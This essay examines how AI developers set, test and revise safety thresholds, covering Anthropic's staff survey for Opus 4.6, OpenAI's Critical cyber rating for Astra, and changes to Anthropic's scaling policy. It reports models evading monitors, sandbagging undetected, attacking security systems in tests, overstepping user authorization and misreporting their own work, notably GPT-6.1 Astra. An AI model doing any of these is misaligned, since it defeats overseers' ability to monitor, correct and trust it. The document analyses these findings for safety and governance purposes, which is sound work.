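Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 argued that these tests cover only short pieces of a researcher's work. The company expected the model to lose its way over several weeks and to collaborate badly, and noted that the model had barely reached some thresholds. To support this, it surveyed 18 staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours assessing the model on their own work. None thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with serious caveats.

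Under Anthropic's written rule for this survey, the model would be below the threshold if fewer than half of the 18 participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the group's median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. This rule was lenient, because eight participants could have said the model could replace a junior researcher and Anthropic could still have concluded that it was below the threshold.

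For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the rule and said only that if a model had reached the threshold, it would expect many positive answers from staff across most or all of its fields of work. It made the question more demanding by asking whether the model could become a replacement within three months, given better tools. Eleven of the 16 participants thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

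Some of those five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's outside review of this evidence, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reports that one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the participants, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was more worried about the answer options, the lowest of which was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every participant had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous result in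 favour of a rule-out.

The wording may have encouraged low answers too. The survey's title referred to the threshold, and the table containing the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them, because its own trials with software developers showed that this is hard. The survey also covered only 16 people. Even if they had been a random sample of staff and all had said no, a 95% confidence interval would have allowed for up to about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing.

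These faults did not necessarily change the verdict. Five of 16 is under half, so the original answers would have satisfied the rule for Opus 4.5 without any follow-up. METR agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. However, it relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model having automated any key field of research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence from public use on launch day. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report.

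Anthropic disclosed much of this. It published the original answers, called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", and said it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason, it had committed to writing sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the threshold.

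This commitment also meant that less depended on the survey. A model at the threshold needed a particular level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that it would not cause serious harm by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic was already preparing that argument for Opus 4.6, to publish shortly after launch. A different survey result might have delayed the launch until the argument was ready, but it probably would not have stopped it. Staff therefore had less reason to slant their answers, and the case for treating the survey as a test that the model had to pass is weaker.

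### A clean result that a dangerous model would also produce

The hardest sign to spot is a reassuring result that an unsafe model could have produced just as easily. Tests for hidden goals are especially prone to this, because a deceptive model would try to look honest.

While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff used the model to debug the test software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could in principle influence the tests meant to measure it. The company considered the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals.

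A LessWrong post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, calls this circular because the tool Anthropic used to look for the problem might be causing it. That objection is right about the second reason but not the first, which is a belief about training that doesn't depend on these test results. But if the conclusion rests mostly on the first reason, the tests have added little, just as Kaur's likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a suspicion unchanged.

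Anthropic also had evidence from reviewing training data, examining the model's internal workings, watching how staff and early customers used it, and bringing in outside testers. A model could not easily have corrupted all of this evidence. But Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors, which makes its clean record with those monitors weaker evidence.

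OpenAI met a similar problem with Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI ran adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, and in broader tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend solely on reading its chain of thought.

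A developer can test whether such an audit would catch a hidden goal. Alder could train ten copies of a model to pursue hidden goals, mix them with ordinary copies, and give them to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors caught only two of the ten, a clean audit of the real model would mean little. If they caught all ten, Alder could be 95% confident that the audit catches at least 74% of models like these. The main weakness is that a goal Alder planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose during training. Even so, a reader would learn more from this detection rate than from a longer list of audits that found nothing.

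### How sound judgement differs

Relying on expert judgement does not by itself show that an evaluation is confirming a launch. When a model is too capable for every available test, a company must either rely on the judgement of people who have worked with it or treat it as dangerous by default. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic was right to release the model even though its system for making such decisions had broken down, and adds that every other company's system is worse.

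Judgement can also go against the developer. In August 2026 OpenAI combined several days of test results for Astra, its next flagship, with expert assessments. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion that went against its commercial interests. Anthropic had used broadly the same mixture of scores and informed opinion for Opus 4.6. One such case doesn't prove that OpenAI's experts are impartial, but it shows that their answer was not decided in advance.

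A reader can check this more systematically by following a company for several years. Suppose its experts conclude on ten occasions that a model is below a threshold, and are 80% confident each time. If their confidence is justified, we should expect about two of the ten models to have been above the threshold, and there is only about an 11% chance that all ten were below it. A company that never revises such a judgement probably either had much better evidence than it claimed or isn't looking for its mistakes.

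Another sign is that evaluators scrutinize unwelcome answers more than welcome ones. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for contacting the five staff whose answers seemed inconsistent. But if two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, and the correct result might have been two out of 16. Anthropic could have asked everyone, or a random sample from both groups, the same neutral follow-up question. METR recommends allowing any percentage as an answer, surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and reporting how long participants had used the model.

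Sound judgement also rests on claims that someone can check. Anthropic's statement that a model lacks the coherence of a junior researcher would be hard to refute on its own. For Opus 4.6, the company also looked at its own staff's use of the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. That evidence could have contradicted the statement. Anthropic could make it stronger by publishing how many tasks it examined and what failure rate would have worried it.

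### Questions to put to a system card

If a card leaves one of these questions unanswered, that does not prove the developer acted in bad faith. The first two questions matter most, because their answers show whether a bad result could have changed the launch decision. The right-hand column applies the questions to the testing of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Question | For Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Which result would have changed the conclusion? | Anthropic gave thresholds for many individual tests, but none for the staff survey |
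| What would the company then have done differently? | For the research threshold, little beyond finishing a report it was already writing |
| Did the testers see the model at its strongest? | They tested several snapshots, some with safeguards removed, and counted the best score from any of them; an experimental harness still more than doubled one result |
| How long did outsiders have before launch? | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week for its biology testing |
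| What has changed since the last model's tests? | The virology limit became harder to reach, and the survey had a new question and a wider mix of staff |
| Did anyone check the reassuring results as hard as the worrying ones? | In the survey, Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers |
| Would a model that was hiding something have got a different result? | Perhaps; the model helped to fix its own tests, but Anthropic also used evidence that it could not easily have influenced |
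| Who could object, and could they do so in public? | An internal team criticised the findings before the decision; METR published its criticisms afterwards, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication |
| Who made the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

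## Acting when a threshold is reached or cannot be ruled out

Under its protocol for the laboratory questions, Alder treats a model as having reached the threshold if the tests cannot rule that out. Anthropic and OpenAI did the same with real models in 2025. In 2026, the two companies delayed, restricted or cancelled releases because of test results, sometimes when no published threshold required it.

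### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It had clearly ruled the ability out for all its previous models, but said Opus 4 had improved too much in this area for it to do so again. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and added measures to block help with such weapons. It ruled out the ability for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released the same day under the old safeguards.

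In this case, Anthropic followed a written policy that required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Staff still had to judge whether the evidence was good enough to clear the model, but the policy already set out what would happen if it was not.

OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help to create known threats. That spring, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of this ability. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached that point, but chose to treat it as High. The framework therefore required better security and, before release, safeguards against misuse.

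Neither company stopped a launch. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology, so it could be cautious in July.

This rule's main benefit is that it reverses the burden of proof. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that the seals would fail, whereas this rule would have required NASA to show that they would hold. The rule also removes a reason to test badly. A company that must add safeguards only when a test proves danger can save money by running a weak test. If it must add them unless a test rules out danger, it has a financial reason to pay for a better test.

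The rule works best when the precaution has little downside. Suppose launching a safe model gains 1, launching a dangerous one loses 13, and safeguards reduce the payoff by 0.05 but prevent 80% of the loss from a dangerous model. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. If the company has no safeguards and can only launch or hold back, it should hold back when the chance is above about 7%. On these numbers, a 3% chance of danger justifies adding safeguards but not holding back the launch.

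OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company has also warned users that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

Another drawback is that the label becomes less informative. Once a company has decided to treat a model as High, it has less reason to find out whether the model has reached that threshold. Two models with the same rating may then differ greatly, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold or the company is just being careful. The rating also stops affecting the company's plans once every new flagship model gets it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By August, only a Critical rating could still change its plans,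 and the framework prescribes a much more demanding response to that rating.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

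After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and announced this the next day. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

The tests supported the rating fairly well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

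OpenAI could have argued that the first definition was not met, because it refers to "many" critical systems and a browser and an operating system are not many, but it didn't.

| What the framework requires at the Critical level | What OpenAI did | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Action when a model has the abilities described | Tightened controls on 7 August, before it had confirmed that Astra had them | OpenAI acted on a doubt |
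| A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls, and continued work that met them | A partial halt |
| Safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Isolated the model's environments, encrypted its weights more strongly and monitored its use of tools | The right kind of action, but the framework gives no measure of "sufficiently" |
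| Safeguards before release that do the same | Kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers | As above |

The second row is the most doubtful match. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this, but the framework calls for a halt. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

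OpenAI could defend the partial halt by saying that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that its new standards were in place by 1 September, so it had no reason to keep waiting. It was also moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, and nobody can test a model's safeguards without running the model. These arguments are reasonable, but if they are right, the halt need never bind OpenAI, because the company decides both when to confirm a rating and when its standards count as specified. It gave no date for the standards in any of its three announcements between 7 August and 1 September.

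The framework refers to an appendix for the High level's standards but left the Critical level's standards for OpenAI to write later. That was understandable in April 2025, when nobody knew what a Critical model would look like, and halting until the standards are written is a sensible stopgap. But as a result, OpenAI wrote the conditions for Astra's release while that release was on hold, and released the model 28 days after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level.

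#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, using the framework's phrase. As evidence that they limit misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would get past Astra's refusals at least once 59% of the time, and past Sol's more than 99% of the time. OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers and applies stricter limits to high-risk accounts, so the share of attackers who get useful help should be much lower. But *Path to Astra* doesn't specify what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

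The rating's clearest effect on the launch was to restrict access. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released model would help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits. Trusted users would get more advanced help later.

The safeguards also had to cover attacks that the model might carry out on its own. OpenAI set up tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although even 100 tests without an attempt would not rule out a true rate as high as 3%.

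OpenAI also found that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Under the framework, if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area and can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards should be "robust to the discovered capability". The framework lists this only as a potential response, so it did not clearly bar the release.

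OpenAI answered that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra had done better than Sol in its broader tests. But a model that can underperform undetected might also be able to behave well for a test. OpenAI said it was taking the trend seriously and continuing to investigate.

#### How much the framework decided

It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the framework, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. *Path to Astra* describes the pause as a response to the attack, whereas the 18 August announcement gave both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI would probably have paused some work even without a written threshold.

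Other measures followed more directly from the rating. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not just in training and evaluation, and applied its strictest security to all work with the model. It had also publicly committed to protecting a Critical model during development. This matters because the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, before any release. The written framework gave OpenAI a definition to test against and a reason to act before launch. OpenAI's staff and leaders used their judgement at the time to decide how much work to pause, what the new standards should be and when Astra had met them.

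### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said this was because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorized and did not report its work well enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, inaccurately described what it had done.

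These statements don't show that OpenAI had fixed the threshold in advance. Jain gave no score or limit, and didn't say when the company had set one. The framework's tracked categories cover what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, so a model doesn't reach any of their thresholds by exceeding a user's instructions. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra that could block internal use, and it may have had a similar internal limit for releases, but outsiders cannot check whether such a limit existed before the results came in.

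Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stops at every obstacle stays within its authorization but gets less done. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. Anyone setting a threshold for this kind of behaviour therefore has to specify how much overstepping is acceptable for a given gain in persistence. If OpenAI decided that only after seeing both results, it could have justified either decision.

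The bar may have been that a new model must not be worse than the last one. The faults OpenAI described were mostly comparisons with GPT-6 Astra. This rule is easy to fix in advance because nobody has to choose a number, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes both models' results on the same tests. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions, which makes such comparisons easier.

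The next model's release makes that explanation less likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI released them despite this decline in one of the two areas that had led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, possibly for good reason. The decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have considered leaving out an obstacle less serious than misreporting an action. But without a published limit, readers can't tell whether one of these explanations is right or OpenAI lowered its standard.

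It is also unclear how much this decision was about safety. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman called it part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risk, so the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable launch for safety. It was still a sacrifice, because OpenAI had to drop a planned flagship release just before its annual developer conference. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, called the decision a welcome sign but said that independent regulators should also verify safety.

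The case also supports those who want room for judgement. If OpenAI had looked only at the thresholds for dangerous abilities, it would have had no reason to treat GPT-6.1 Astra differently from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem from earlier in the year, when a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. None of the existing tests had captured these failures, so a company that allowed only its planned tests to stop a model would have had to leave this one running. OpenAI instead paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

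### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. According to KBC, the company said the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs to release to the public, then released a version of it several months later.

The reported reason for the decision on Mythos Preview was a judgement about the model's capability that wasn't tied to a score or limit. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but treated hacking as an area for further investigation. Unless Anthropic had set a limit on bug-finding by the time it tested Mythos Preview, it made a fresh judgement that was more cautious than the 2025 thresholds required. The decision therefore resembles the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, though the concern there was the model's bad behaviour rather than its capability.

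A company that withholds a model without a written rule probably has no written rule for releasing it later either. Waiting can make a model that finds software flaws less dangerous, because software makers have time to fix those flaws. When it withholds such a model, the company could say that it will wait until, for example, the makers of the most widely used programs have fixed 90% of the serious flaws it has reported to them. Outsiders could then check whether the later release met that condition.

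### Reviews at each stage

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its safety reviews to work done before a release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. The model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

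During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees may then give a model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same announcement. At that point, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the system around it.

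On 20 September, a model still in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings, so a review at launch would have come too late. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is the right question, but the phrase doesn't specify which results would keep a model from advancing. OpenAI also says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group will review.

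#### The guidelines for safety cases

In September, OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases about frontier training. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes them as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. A safety case written under them could therefore support a decision to train a model but would not be enough for a decision to launch it.

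Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set specific thresholds that would block further work. They should also keep records that nobody can alter afterwards, and use monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. In Mowshowitz's outline, staff write dissents before a run explaining how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must give their approval. He would add the board and some technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management.

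As both accounts describe them, the guidelines call for blocking thresholds but give no values, because a score on one company's tests may mean little on another's. But OpenAI could still publish the values it uses for its own models. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice but would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced model.

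OpenAI has written a much more precise rule for its monitoring system. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so unresolved doubt is enough to require a pause. This rule is easier to accept because pausing one training run costs far less than delaying a launch. OpenAI could write a similar rule for launches, delaying a release if the Safety Advisory Group had not cleared a worrying result by a stated date.

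#### A proposal to show safeguards first

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed something closer to this for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability limit. For Astra, OpenAI specified many of its safeguards only after test results had raised concern.

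OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is useful because developers can measure it throughout training. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

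For the first limit, OpenAI suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Whether either Astra model would have passed depends on how much monitoring counts as adequate. The proposal does not specify this or who would enforce the limits.

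## Changing a threshold after it is set, and what holds a developer to it

Suppose Alder's next model scores 57%, and the company raises its threshold from 50% to 60% before anyone acts on the result. Alder has technically kept to its written rule, but a threshold doesn't constrain a developer that can change it at will. If Alder had instead promised never to change the threshold, it would have been stuck with 50% even after biologists showed that Alder's test questions had little to do with making weapons.

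### Rules and discretion

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how a government that picks the best policy at every moment can leave everyone worse off, even if it shares its citizens' goals and understands the economy well. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government can discourage building by announcing that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy. People who foresee this build there anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences.

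Much of a safety threshold's effect also comes before any model reaches it. Suppose preparing safeguards in time would cost Alder 2, and holding back a finished model until they are ready would cost 10. If staff believe the threshold will hold, they prepare. If they expect managers to amend it, they can save the 2. When the model then reaches the threshold without safeguards, amending the rule looks better than losing 10, so the model launches unprotected even though each decision was sensible when it was made.

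The argument depends on someone working out a good rule beforehand, which AI developers often can't do. But Kydland and Prescott allowed for rules to change, slowly except in emergencies. They preferred simple rules, because people can easily see when a government departs from them. They suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only two years later. Two years is too long for AI, since Anthropic's policy went from its first version to its third in 29 months. But if a change to a threshold took effect only after the current launch, that would remove much of the temptation to loosen the threshold.

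### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow what happened to each promise.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set fixed testing intervals and promised a pause if safeguards lagged |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Doubled the testing interval and left more to judgement |
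| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two and added one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment, redefined the research threshold, added Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's trustees request outside reviews |
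| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The first version of the policy was specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. Reviewing its first year, the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts. In one field, testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover growth to six times the scale. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

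In the second version of its policy, Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed testing. It also acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict how far a larger model would exceed the current one, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It concluded that the policy needed to be more flexible and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

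The case for the longer interval is reasonable, since a late test with good elicitation is worth more than a punctual test without it. Still, Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by extending the interval by three months. It could have kept the deadline and allowed a short extension with a published reason. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses, which nobody would have found if the policy had required only "regular" testing.

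#### The security amendment before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff who work for a hostile government. Anthropic extended the exclusion to any insider who is sophisticated or state-compromised, and called the revision minor.

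The amendment kept the capability threshold the same but changed what Anthropic had to do once a model reached it. A company can loosen a rule by changing either the threshold or the response it requires, so anyone who watches only the thresholds will miss changes to the response.

A sensible reason to narrow the standard is that a skilled employee with legitimate access is far harder to stop than an outside hacker. A company that claims it can stop such an employee may be promising too much. But the timing makes it unclear whether Anthropic was correcting an unrealistic promise or had found that it could not keep the promise by the launch date. It could have avoided this doubt by making the change months earlier, or by applying it only to the model after Opus 4.

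### What version 3.0 changed

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language.

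The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises on its own to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same.

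Anthropic's old policy always allowed it to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. The 2023 version required an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened this to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy Anthropic would start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did not follow. Under the new one it starts from weaker future safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies make Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals, but if nobody can establish what those rivals are doing, only the old policy keeps the strong safeguards in place.

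Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job, which Anthropic had only just ruled out for Claude Opus 4.6. It kept a threshold close to the next one up, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that reached AI R&D-4 would have required a written safety argument. Version 3.0 only recommends such an argument to the industry, although Anthropic's new reports may contain some of the same analysis.

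Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the pause commitment. Each report covers all released models, plus unreleased ones that could pose significant extra risk. It assesses both total and marginal risk, and explains why the company is continuing rather than pausing. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

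Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "no hard commitments". One of these non-binding goals was still testable. Anthropic aimed, by January 2027, to find ways round its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. It recorded success on 6 October 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran from April to September. The old wording stays in a public archive. Other goals were less demanding. Anthropic met one in April 2026 by launching some ambitious research projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

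### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who described if-then commitments in 2024, later led the work on version 3.0. He and Anthropic defend it on three main grounds.

The first is that expensive consequences give a company a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold. If declaring means a long pause, everyone in the company has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 100 if outsiders discover that it hid a crossing. It declares only if the expected loss from hiding is greater than the loss from declaring. The table shows how sure the company must be that its model has crossed the threshold before declaring brings the smaller loss.

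| Cost of declaring | If outsiders would discover 30% of hidden crossings | If they would discover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50, such as a long pause | It never declares | 56% sure |
| 5, such as new safeguards | 17% sure | 6% sure |
| 0.5, such as a written report | 2% sure | 0.6% sure |

A threshold with a severe penalty can produce less information than one with a mild penalty, and less safety if the company does not change its behavior.

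The second reason is that thresholds that looked clear in advance turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so it could treat the model as if it were. But a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case for asking rivals to slow down or a government to step in. Anthropic also came to think that specifying safeguards for abilities two levels away was "overly rigid". According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky stresses how much work the ASL-3 protections took and says that no one can currently reach the highest security level commonly used as a benchmark.

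The third is that one company cannot make AI safe by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments were always supposed to lead to regulation. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause in case a developer without one was close to building more capable models. He now thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely, and he expected from the start that a new kind of policy would change a lot.

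### The objections

Critics answer that the possibility of a pause was the point of the policy. They had expected Anthropic to revise its tests and safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the pause that could follow from them. People who chose where to work, or which laws to campaign for, because of the commitment can't undo those choices. The escape clause is a poor defence against this complaint because Anthropic didn't invoke it, which would have required naming a rival that had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and then making a case to the US government. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was more binding than it was.

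The incentive argument also supports a remedy that Anthropic didn't choose, which is to have someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company then can't stay silent, and the penalty can remain high. In the top row of the table above, the company starts to declare once outsiders are likely to catch it. High penalties also haven't always prevented declarations. Anthropic applied burdensome new safeguards to Opus 4 although it wasn't sure the model required them, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under a framework that called for a halt. These are imperfect counterexamples, since Anthropic had just narrowed its security standard and OpenAI treated the halt as partial.

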